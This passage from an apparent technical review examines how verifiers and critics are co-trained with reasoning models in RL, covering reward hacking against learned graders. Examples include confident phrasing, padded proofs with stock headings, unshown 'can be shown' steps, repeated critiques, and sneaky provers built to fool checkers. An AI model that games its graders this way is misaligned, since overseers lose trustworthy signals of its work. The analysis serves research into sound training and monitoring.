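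The letter task is unusually favourable, though, because a wrong letter in any step normally makes the final answer wrong, so a verifier can hardly judge the answers well without judging the letters well. In mathematics, a solution like B can have a wrong step and a right answer, and training on the final verdict then pushes the verifier towards accepting the wrong step. Even in the letter task, nothing forces the verifier's final verdict to agree with its step verdicts. In one example from the paper, the verifier correctly rejects steps with wrong letters and then approves the whole solution.

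The frozen verifier was also a weak baseline. It had received only a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, mainly to learn the format, and its poor step judgments misdirected the policy's training from the start. The policy began to improve only when the falling α shifted weight to the outcome check. The verifier's accuracy changed little as the policy trained, so updating it probably helped more by teaching it the task than by adapting it to new kinds of solutions. A stronger test would freeze the verifier once it was accurate and then continue training the policy.

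### Whether sampled verdicts resist hacking

*RL Tango* argues that its rewards are harder to hack than PRIME's because the verifier samples its verdicts. The verifier can judge the same step "correct" one time and "incorrect" another, whereas PRIME's critic always gives the same text the same score. The paper doesn't measure this resistance to hacking.

The argument is weak because policy training responds to average rewards. Suppose the verifier accepts a certain flawed step 30% of the time. The step's average reward is (0.3 − 0.7)/K, or −0.4/K. If adding a confident phrase raises the acceptance rate to 80%, the average becomes +0.6/K. Each verdict is still random, but over many rollouts training will favour the phrase. Sampling makes the policy slower to learn both the exploit and genuine improvements.

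A verifier's errors do less damage when they don't depend on what the policy writes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models these errors with two rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones. If those rates are 20% and 10%, right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, 0.9 compared with 0.2. Reward hacking breaks the assumption that the rates are fixed, because the policy learns to write text on which the verifier errs more often.

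Other experiments suggest that written verdicts may be easier to exploit than scores. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) attacked verifiers that check final answers, using tricks such as inserting empty characters or garbled text. These tricks easily fooled every verifier that wrote out its judgments, including fine-tuned ones. An earlier version of the study, *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025), found that verifiers that only output a score were more robust. The study also found that a verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reliably predict how well it resists hacking, so Tango's ProcessBench score can't show whether its verifier is hard to exploit.

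Tango's verifier keeps training, which might close such gaps as they appear. But *Escaping the Verifier* reports that a policy seemed to exploit its co-trained critic's tendency to forget earlier patterns, cycling through ones that each fooled the critic for a while.

Tango has two other protections. The outcome check applies to every solution, and α, the verifier's weight, decays to reduce the risk of hacking late in training. Because that weight is close to zero by then, a stable run is weak evidence that sampling helped. A direct test would train one policy on sampled verdicts and another on the same verifier's probability of "correct", both without the outcome check.

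### Cooper: updating the only reward

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) removes the outcome check from the policy's reward, so it tests online updating more directly than PRIME or Tango. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, VerifyRM, which takes the problem, the correct answer and the policy's whole solution, and outputs one score. A policy can hack VerifyRM in much the same way as a step-level critic, though VerifyRM doesn't score individual steps.

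Cooper uses a learned model because rule-based checks reject many correct answers in unusual formats. The team tested one such check, Math-Verify, on 1,098 labelled solutions, half of them correct. Of the answers it accepted, 96% were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers.

Each training step first updates the policy using VerifyRM's scores, then updates VerifyRM on pairs of solutions. Each pair consists of a recent rollout that Math-Verify accepted and a version of it that an assistant language model rewrote to reach a wrong answer. Math-Verify confirms that the rewritten answer is wrong. The update raises VerifyRM's score for the accepted solution relative to the rewritten one.

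The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Math-Verify, a frozen VerifyRM and an updated VerifyRM. The figures are averages calculated from the individual scores on five math benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| VerifyRM, frozen | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| VerifyRM, updated (Cooper) | 58.0 | 42.7 |

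The paper lists 38.9 as the frozen reward model's result on Qwen, which doesn't match that model's five scores. Around step 120 of that run, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on MATH-500 fell. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The frozen and updated reward models started from the same weights, so this is good evidence that updating can prevent reward hacking even without an outcome check in the reward. The gain over Math-Verify was only about half a point.

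Hong and colleagues also report that VerifyRM's accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout training. They measured it on a fixed test set, not on the policy's latest solutions.

### MetaRM: scoring the critique

Tango rewards its verifier for picking the correct one of two verdicts, which it can often do by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct picks come with flawed reasoning in models that compare two responses, write a critique and pick the better response. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In math problem-solving, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because an open-ended answer is much harder to guess.

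Their remedy is a second reward model, MetaRM, that scores the critiques the policy writes. Some training examples include a human critique, and for these the team labels the policy's critique as good if its main points match the human one closely enough. MetaRM learns from these labels and predicts scores for the rest of the data. The policy earns this extra reward only if it also picked the right response.

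The online version updates MetaRM at every training step before using its scores. Fresh labels are easy to get because the two responses never change, so the same human critique can serve as a reference for each new critique the policy writes. Step labels for a math solution can't be reused this way because every rollout has new steps.

Wang and colleagues tracked the accuracy of a frozen and an updated version of MetaRM on held-out data as the policy trained. The two versions started with similar accuracy, but the frozen one gradually got worse while the updated one stayed accurate. Because the labels concern the content of the critiques, this comes closer than PRIME's comparison of whole solutions to testing whether updates keep a model accurate at judging reasoning as the policy changes. However, the critiques are of chat responses, not steps of a proof or calculation.

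Updating the critic did not prevent all hacking. In long runs, the policy learned to repeat the same critique many times, and its critique reward rose while its picks got worse. An updated critic can only be as reliable as its labels, and here the labelling method was flawed. The team responded by telling the model that compares critiques to check for repetition.

### ARCO and StepORLM: step critics in other fields

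*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a critic that judges each step in writing to agents that answer questions by searching documents. For each search or answer, the critic writes three criteria, such as whether the search targets the right person, and scores the action on each from −1 to 1. The step's reward is the average of the three scores. The policy trains on the outcome check alone for the first few epochs, and then on the critic's scores.

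The critic trains on the same rollouts as the policy, with a loss that pushes the step scores to add up to the outcome:

loss = (sum of step scores − outcome)²

As in PRIME, the outcome doesn't determine how credit is divided between the steps. The loss can't directly change the wording of the criteria, and a penalty keeps that wording close to what the critic learned from GPT-5.4 before reinforcement learning. The scores can therefore adapt more freely than the criteria.

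ARCO had the highest exact-match accuracy on all three question sets with both starting models. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 points, or 4 to 14 questions out of 500. On the HotpotQA questions with Qwen3-4B, it scored 42.8, compared with 41.0 for the best outcome-only method and 38.6 for AgentPRM, whose step critic stays frozen. AgentPRM also estimates step values differently and writes no criteria, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of updating the critic. Removing the written criteria lowered ARCO's score to 39.8.

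In *StepORLM*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) work on operations research, where a policy turns a problem described in words into a mathematical model that a solver can optimise. They argue that judging each step as it appears is short-sighted because modelling decisions depend on each other. For example, declaring the number of trucks as a continuous variable may look harmless until a later step needs whole trucks. Their critic therefore reviews the complete solution before assessing its steps.

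The solver checks the result and the critic assesses the reasoning. *StepORLM* uses both signals to refine the critic and to train the policy with a weighted form of DPO, the pairwise method that iStar uses for its critic. *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026), a later method for the same field, needs no verified answers, step critic or other separate evaluator. It derives detailed feedback from what the solver returns on the policy's own attempts, and it improved accuracy over outcome-only training.

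## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof verifier retrained as its prover improves

RL Tango's verifier learned from known answers, but many proof problems have no final answer to check. For example, every attempt to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n ends with the same conclusion, so a grader has to judge the argument itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a verifier's judgment as the reward and retrains the verifier as the policy, here called the prover, improves. If the verifier starts accepting bad proofs, there is no outcome check to correct it.

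### Right score, wrong reason

The verifier receives a problem and a proof, but no reference solution. It discusses the key steps, summarises any problems and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap scores 0.

For the first training set, the team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and refined them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning with this reward:

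reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the response contains the required parts and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on which problems the verifier reports, so a verifier can get full reward on a flawed proof by reporting a nonexistent error and giving the right score.

To prevent this, the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's analysis. Its training data came from experts, who rated analyses by the first verifier. The meta-verifier gives 0 if every reported problem is invented and 0.5 if only some are. It gives 1 if all the problems are real, the verifier's score fits them, and the analysis is accurately worded. The verifier's reward is multiplied by this rating.

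Suppose a proof of the divisibility claim calculates n³ − n for n = 1, 2 and 3, gets 0, 6 and 24, and concludes that the claim holds for every integer. The expert scores the proof 0, because three cases can't establish a claim about all integers.

| Problem the verifier reports | Verifier's score | Reward without the second check | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward with the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
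| Three cases don't cover every integer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3³ − 3 is 18, not 24 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows the invented reason, since 3³ − 3 is 24. In the last row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to an analysis that missed a fatal flaw, because its instructions limit it to judging the problems that an analysis reports.

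The expert's score guards against that miss, but it gives less protection against missing minor gaps. If the expert's score is 0.5, a verifier that approves the proof gets a reward of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while one that gives the right score for an invented reason gets 0. A verifier that can't find the gap therefore does better by approving the proof.

Adding the second check raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and the verifier still scored proofs as accurately as before. The meta-verifier both measured that quality and supplied the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier adapting to it. The rise mostly reflects fewer invented problems, because the rating doesn't penalise the verifier for missing real ones.

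### Training the prover on its proofs and its honesty

The prover starts from the trained verifier's weights and learns with GRPO. It writes a proof and then assesses that proof in the verifier's format. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment because their prover tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward combines both parts:

reward = format × [0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |prover's own score − proof score|) × meta-verifier's rating]

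The proof score comes from the verifier, and the rating applies to the prover's self-assessment. If the prover reports only real problems, the reward works out as follows:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Whenever the verifier detects a flaw, the prover gets a higher reward for admitting it than for denying it. But if the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a 1, a prover that claims the proof is correct gets a reward of 1.00, while one that reports the fatal error and scores the proof 0 gets 0.76. Training then teaches the prover to miss the errors that the verifier misses.

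The verifier comments on individual steps, but the prover's reward is a single number for the whole response, and GRPO gives every token the same advantage. In the three-case proof, the correct arithmetic would lose as much credit as the invalid conclusion. The comments help the prover more directly at test time, when it uses them to revise its proof.

### Labelling new proofs by repeated verification

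Each training iteration updates the verifier first and then the prover, so the verifier stays fixed while the prover trains. PRIME instead updates its critic after every batch. From the second iteration on, the verifier starts from a model that can both verify and write proofs. The team builds this model through rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own outputs after filtering out the poor ones.

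The verifier also needs labels for the prover's new proofs, whose errors become harder to spot as the prover improves. Human annotators labelled them at first, with several verifier analyses per proof to point out possible problems. The team then automated the work with this rule:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. Each analysis with a score of 0 or 0.5 gets m meta-verifications, and it counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
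3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to human experts.

Shao and colleagues don't give values for n, m and k. With n = 8 and k = 2, the rule would treat these proofs as follows:

| Scores in the eight analyses | Analyses that meta-verification confirms | Label |
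|---|---|---|
| Three 0s, five 1s | Two of the 0s | 0 |
| Two 0.5s, six 1s | None | 1 |
| One 0, seven 1s | The 0 | None (discard or ask an expert) |
| One 0, three 0.5s, four 1s | All three 0.5s, but not the 0 | None (discard or ask an expert) |

The last proof gets no label because only the lowest score counts, even though three analyses agree on a less serious problem.

The rule relies on the observations that more attempts are more likely to find a real error and that confirming a reported error is easier than finding it. If each of 32 independent attempts has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one finds it.

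In the last two training iterations, this procedure replaced human annotators entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they don't report an agreement rate or how many proofs the experts checked.

### Errors that every attempt misses

Repeated attempts help only if each one has some chance of finding the error. Of 100 new proofs, for example, 60 might be correct, 30 might have flaws that each attempt finds 20% of the time, and 10 might have flaws that the verifier never recognises. After 32 attempts on each proof, the verifier would have caught nearly all of the 30. However many more attempts it made, the other 10 would still get a label of 1 along with the 60 correct proofs, so one in seven of those labels would be wrong.

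Meta-verification can't help with these 10 proofs, because it has no reported problem to check. Retraining can also reinforce the error, because a later version of the verifier that detects the flaw and scores the proof 0 receives a reward of 0 for not matching the false label of 1.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured example of unanimous error. Its proof system uses three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the released model, one with further reinforcement learning (RL) and one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The RL version used most of DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design but dropped the self-assessment term.

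The team tested the three Nemotron versions as verifiers by having each one judge 300 proofs, eight times per proof. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which proofs were correct.

| Judges | Full scores needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
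| RL and SFT versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| All three versions | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

Combining differently trained judges helps. On its own, the SFT version accepted eight incorrect proofs, and the RL version rejected six of them. But two flawed proofs got full marks in all 24 judgments. One had only a minor formal fault, while the other relied on an invalid symmetry argument and its result was disproved by a counterexample.

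The 16-judgment panel accepted 25 proofs, so those two make up 8% of its acceptances. For labelling, this share matters more than the 1.1% rate because it corresponds to the share of false labels among proofs marked correct. DeepSeek's rule differs from the panel's, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

A jury of language models can also overrate proofs. Official graders gave the Nemotron system's entry in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own verifier and the model jury had both estimated about 32. They had overrated the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the gap to a blind spot the models share.

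### Competition results and what the experts marked

For its competition results, DeepSeekMath-V2 ran a large search at test time. It began with 64 proofs per problem and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised each of the 64 best proofs using eight of its analyses, favouring those that reported problems. The search ran for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 verifications. Mathematical experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs.

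| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results reach gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 is well above the best human score of 90. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, DeepSeek's experts gave the model 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) regraded the same proofs with a language model and got 99.5% and 57.7%. The averages are close, but the experts and the language model could still have disagreed about individual proofs.

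Human experts marked late-stage proofs, which is stronger evidence than most co-training studies offer. However, DeepSeek arranged the marking, and it covered the best proofs from the finished model's search rather than typical proofs from each training iteration. Shao and colleagues also report that the proofs of all fully solved problems passed all 64 verifications. The number of proofs that passed all 64 but that the experts found to be wrong would be better evidence of how well the verifier works.

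In two other experiments, only the final verifier graded the proofs. One compared DeepSeekMath-V2's single attempts at 91 problems with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other measured how proofs improved over repeated revisions. Neither experiment could reveal errors that the verifier and the prover share.

The competition results show that a prover trained on a verifier's judgments can write proofs that experts accept, but not how much retraining the verifier contributed. The first verifier and the test-time search may account for much of the success. Shao and colleagues don't report the verifier's accuracy after each iteration, and they didn't train a comparison prover against a verifier frozen after the first iteration. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *QED-Nano* that DeepSeek released neither the training data nor the reward functions, so outsiders would struggle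 to run this comparison.

### Frozen and updated verifiers elsewhere

Two studies outside proof writing did make this kind of comparison. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the policy reached 18.2% accuracy on AIME 2025 with one attempt per problem when the verifier was trained alongside it, and 9.8% when the verifier was left unchanged. The unchanged verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the policy improved. *V1* (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to compare them. Training it to compare its current programs gave better results on every benchmark than training it to compare programs sampled before training.

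The clearest record of a proof judge losing accuracy comes from a failed training run at the Chinese company MiniMax. The company's paper *MaxProof* describes how its M2 model learned to write proofs from the scores of a single judge, which used a marking scheme for each problem. MiniMax later compared these scores with those of an independent scorer. During training, the share of proofs that the judge rated at least 0.7 but the independent scorer rated at most 0.3 rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

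The proofs had changed in ways that the judge scored more highly. Their average length grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and 70–80% of them began using stock headings such as "Verification". The share opening with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. At difficult points, the model often wrote that something "can be shown" without showing it.

MiniMax considered its own models too weak at verification to follow DeepSeek's approach, so for its next model, M3, it used outside models as judges, without retraining them, and made high scores harder to get. Simple rules give malformed or overlong proofs a zero, and a language model rewrites the rest in a uniform style. Three judge configurations then score each proof, some with a marking scheme and some without. The lowest score becomes the reward for the whole proof, so a flawed proof earns a high reward only if all three configurations score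 it highly.

MiniMax accepts that this rejects more correct proofs and slows training, because it considers false approvals more dangerous. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that M3 with test-time search scored 35 of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. MiniMax's account doesn't give M3's rate of false approvals, so the improvement over M2's judge remains unmeasured.

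M3 also has its own verifier, trained on the judges' records after the proof training. Its reward puts a weight of 0.7 on describing the right errors and 0.3 on the overall verdict. DeepSeek's meta-verifier checks only the errors that an analysis mentions, whereas M3's reward compares them with a reference list, so the verifier can also lose reward for missing a listed error.

Other recent provers also rely on judges that stay fixed during training. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used the finished DeepSeekMath-V2 to give each proof a single score of 0 or 1. Before scoring, they replaced badly formatted or highly repetitive responses with a safe default answer so that the prover couldn't use them to exploit the judge. With test-time search, their much smaller 30-billion-parameter model scored 35 points on the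 same two olympiads as M3. Qu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter prover with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, using a seven-point marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for each problem.

A retrained verifier would be less likely to learn its own mistakes if some of its labels came from another source. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) rewards its verifier for agreeing with expert assessments of each proof, though that verifier was built to evaluate proofs, not to train a prover. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step-level supervision from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean could expose an invalid step that every language-model judge accepts, but only if the formal version of the step matches what the prover wrote.

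## Self-Play Critic: an opponent that inserts errors into correct solutions

DeepSeek's verifier has to find the errors in a new proof before it can label the proof. Self-Play Critic (SPC) instead starts with a correct step. One model rewrites the step to make it wrong, and a critic tries to catch the error. Both models learn from the result, so the errors can become harder to spot as the critic improves.

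In *SPC* (released April 2025, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one as the "sneaky generator" that writes the errors and the other as the critic. The models that solve the math problems stay fixed, so the study can show a critic improving against an opponent, but not keeping pace with a reasoning policy as it trains.

### Prover-verifier games

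An earlier version of this game used whole solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) aimed to make language models write solutions that are easy to check. A large model, the prover, solves grade-school math problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, gives each solution a single score. The verifier's training labels come from the known answers. The prover takes one of two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover earns it for wrong ones that score highly.

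Each round trains the verifier first and then the prover, both starting from their original weights. Only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. It is a mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of all previous rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

Sneaky provers needed more and more training over the rounds to fool the verifier. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and the verifier did not become more robust when the two had equal compute, perhaps because a prover similar to its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. In SPC, however, the critic improved even though the two models are the same size.

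Unlike SPC, the prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues also trains a model to solve problems. They mixed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each round's helpful prover and had that round's verifier pick the best one. Later verifiers picked a correct solution more often. This suggests the verifier kept pace with the prover on whole solutions, although the prover was also learning to write solutions that the verifier could check easily.

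The helpful prover ended up less accurate than a prover trained on the outcome check alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a separate translator to turn the solver's work into a checkable proof, so one model doesn't have to both solve the problem and make the solution checkable. Its sneaky translator receives the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. SPC's generator has a similar advantage because it starts from a correct step. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested using a sneaky prover to produce flawed text for training critics.

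### Preparing the generator and the critic

SPC first teaches each model its role through supervised fine-tuning, using the human step labels in PRM800K. That dataset includes pairs of correct and incorrect steps that continue the same partial solution. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote out how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one, choosing from five types of error:

- faulty logic
- wrong calculations
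- misunderstood conditions
- wrong rules or formulas
- wrong approaches

The generator learned from 13,000 of these conversions.

For the critic's training data, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote long critiques of PRM800K steps. GPT-4o condensed each one into a summary of the solution so far, a short critique of the latest step and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The team kept only critiques whose verdict matched the human label. This left about 21,800 examples, 9,400 on correct steps and 12,400 on incorrect ones.

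The paper's claim that SPC removes the need for manual step labels applies only to the self-play game. Both players learn their roles from human labels, and the team didn't test a version without those labels.

### Which altered steps count as wrong

The game starts with solutions from three fixed solvers: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Each solver first attempts a problem four times, and the team drops the problem for that solver if all four attempts fail. About 90% of the final data comes from problems where one or two attempts succeeded, and the rest comes from easier ones.

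The team then picks a random step from each correct solution. The generator sees the problem, the earlier steps and the chosen step, and writes an altered version of that step. The altered step may still be correct, so the team tests it by having the solver finish the solution several times from each version. The pair enters the game only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do.

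Chen and colleagues don't give the number of continuations. The following example uses eight, with invented success counts, to show how the rule would work on the 16/64 problem, where the original step divides both numbers by 16.

| Altered step | Successes from the original | Successes from the altered step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide both numbers by 16, giving 1/3 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Kept as a wrong step |
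| Divide both numbers by 16, giving 1/3 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Dropped |
| Divide both numbers by 8, giving 2/9 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | Dropped |
| Strike out the 6 in both numbers | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Dropped |

In the third row, the solver corrects the mistake in one continuation, which is enough to exclude the step. In the last row, the invalid cancellation leads to the right answer every time. An error therefore never enters the critic's training data if the solver recovers from it even once. If the solver has a 50% chance of recovering in each continuation, the chance that all eight fail is only 0.4%. Even with a 10% chance of recovery, the rule would drop the error more than half the time.

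The generator also receives a negative reward for these steps, so training discourages it from writing them. But a critic needs to catch such errors, because they are common on hard problems and an outcome check can't detect them.

Because of the lucky cancellation, the first step of solution B could even enter the data mislabeled as correct. SPC takes its examples of correct steps from solutions with right answers, such as B, and this step would pass the 75% test.

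The rule does address a weakness of *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels, which mark a step as wrong whenever all its continuations fail. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared labels of this kind with the expert labels in ProcessBench and found that correct steps marked as wrong were concentrated in problems the solver rarely solved. SPC's 75% requirement excludes most such problems, since failures after the altered step aren't evidence of an error if the solver also often fails from the original step.

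The opposite mistake, marking a wrong step as correct, depended more on the solver. For the stronger solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, these mistakes were concentrated in problems it usually solved, because it could often repair the error. SPC selects for similar problems, since it requires the solver to succeed from the original step. With a strong solver, the rule will therefore reject many real errors and keep mainly the most damaging ones.

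*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human labels on PRM800K. Across seven solvers, the hard labels were right for only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Labels from a general-purpose solver with 32 billion parameters were only about two points more accurate than labels from one with 7 billion. SPC's labels are probably more accurate because its rule is stricter, but Chen and colleagues don't report having people check them.

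Xie and colleagues improved their labels by having a language model read the successful continuations. If a continuation explicitly corrected the step being labeled, they counted it as a failure for that step. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both solver and judge, label accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.2%. The same check could let SPC keep the error in the third row, since the only successful continuation corrected the altered step. It wouldn't help with the lucky cancellation, because no continuation corrects that error.

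*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) describes the same limit in a self-play loop that learns from running programs. Outside feedback corrected only the errors that it could contradict and that the data filter let through.

### Rewards and training data

The critic judges the altered steps that pass the continuation test. The generator earns a positive reward only if its altered step causes the solver to fail and the critic misses the error.

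| Altered step | Critic's verdict | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the continuation test | None | −1 | None |
| Passes the test | Incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| Passes the test | Correct | +1 | −1 |

The critic also judges unaltered steps, so it can't win by rejecting everything. It gets +1 for approving a correct step and −1 for rejecting one.

Each round, the generator's training data contains 2,000 examples of each of the three outcomes in the table, although wins are much rarer in practice. The first generator's steps defeated the 7-billion-parameter Qwen solver 21.5% of the time, and the first critic missed 20.6% of those, so only about 4.4% of all attempts earned a positive reward. At that rate, collecting 2,000 wins would take about 45,000 altered steps, each requiring a set of continuations.

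Self-Play Critic trains both models with offline reinforcement learning. It collects a complete set of games and then trains on it, whereas PRIME samples new solutions before every update. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the average reward, with a small penalty for moving away from the initial model. With the 1:1:1 mix, the generator's average reward is −1/3. Ignoring the penalty, a win gets an advantage of +1.33 and each type of loss gets −0.67. Wins and losses therefore have equal total weight, even though there are twice as many losses.

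The team tested a generator trained without the altered steps that failed to defeat the solver. Such a generator could learn to fool the critic with harmless changes. After one round, only 12.1% of its steps defeated the solver, compared with 25.4% for the normal version. The critic also missed fewer of the errors that remained, 19.6% instead of 32.5%.

For each altered step that passes the test, the critic writes four critiques. When some are right and some are wrong, the team can pair a right critique with a wrong one and train the critic on the pair. Both critiques are of the same step, so differences in problem difficulty don't affect the comparison. GRPO similarly compares several solutions to one problem. Training on these pairs raised the critic's accuracy after the first round to 76.8%, compared with 75.0% without them.

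### Gains, and a failed second round

The first round used 6,400 examples for the critic, half of them right judgments and half wrong. The second round added 6,800. Chen and colleagues tested each critic on individual ProcessBench steps, half of them correct and half wrong, so guessing would score 50%. These accuracies aren't comparable with the F1 scores in earlier sections.

| Critic | ProcessBench accuracy |
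|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any training | 62.8 |
| SPC after supervised fine-tuning | 70.8 |
| SPC after round 1 | 76.8 |
| SPC after round 2 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 |

After one round of self-play, SPC outperformed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that wrote the critiques SPC was first trained on. The second round added only 0.9 points overall, and accuracy on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark, fell from 70.3% to 69.2%. The final critic also trained on about twice as much game data as the round-1 critic. It is unclear whether the small gain came from the stronger opponent or the extra data, because there is no comparison with a critic trained on the same amount of data from the first generator.

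The test labels may also contain errors. Chen and colleagues report taking one correct step from each correct ProcessBench solution, for a total of 1,700. But 1,700 is the number of solutions with a correct final answer, and the annotators recruited by Zheng and colleagues found only 1,179 solutions free of errors. If the SPC team selected solutions by their final answers, up to 521 of its "correct" steps came from solutions containing a mistake, and some of those steps could be wrong.

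The first attempt at round 2 made the critic worse. The team paired the updated generator with the updated critic, collected new games and mixed them with the round-1 data. The critic trained on this mixture scored 72.0%, down from 76.8%. A version without paired critiques also declined, from 75.0% to 71.6%.

The problem seems to have been that the critic had become too strong for the generator. The table shows how often each generator's errors made the solver fail, and how often each critic then missed those errors.

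| Generator | Defeats the solver | Missed by the first critic | Missed by the round-1 critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| After round 1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| After round 2 | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% |

The updated generator won only 13.2% of its games against the updated critic. Chen and colleagues suggest that the critic learned little from such one-sided games and may have overfitted. In the version that worked, the updated generator played the first critic and won 32.5% of the time. The team then retrained the first critic on the data from both rounds, and it reached 77.7%.

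The two versions differ in more than the opponent's win rate. In the successful one, the first critic wrote all the critiques in the training data, and training started from that critic. The failed version's data mixed critiques from two critics. Offline reinforcement learning adjusts for differences between the model that wrote the data and the model in training, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as those differences grow. The paper doesn't specify which critic the failed version started from. Playing the updated critic against a stronger generator, with a win rate near 30%, would help separate the effect of balance from that of mixing critics.

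In the successful version, the two models also adapt to each other less than the term "self-play" suggests. Both of its sets of games record the first critic's mistakes, and the updated critic's mistakes appear only in the version that failed. No critic trained against the round-2 generator, and the paper doesn't report how the final critic performs against it. SPC therefore shows that a critic can benefit from one update to its opponent, but not that the two models can keep improving each other.

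The generator's win rate against the first critic fell slightly in round 2, from 32.5% to 30.3%, but a larger share of its altered steps defeated the solver. The share of all attempts that defeated both models, which is the product of these two rates, rose from 8.3% to 10.2%.

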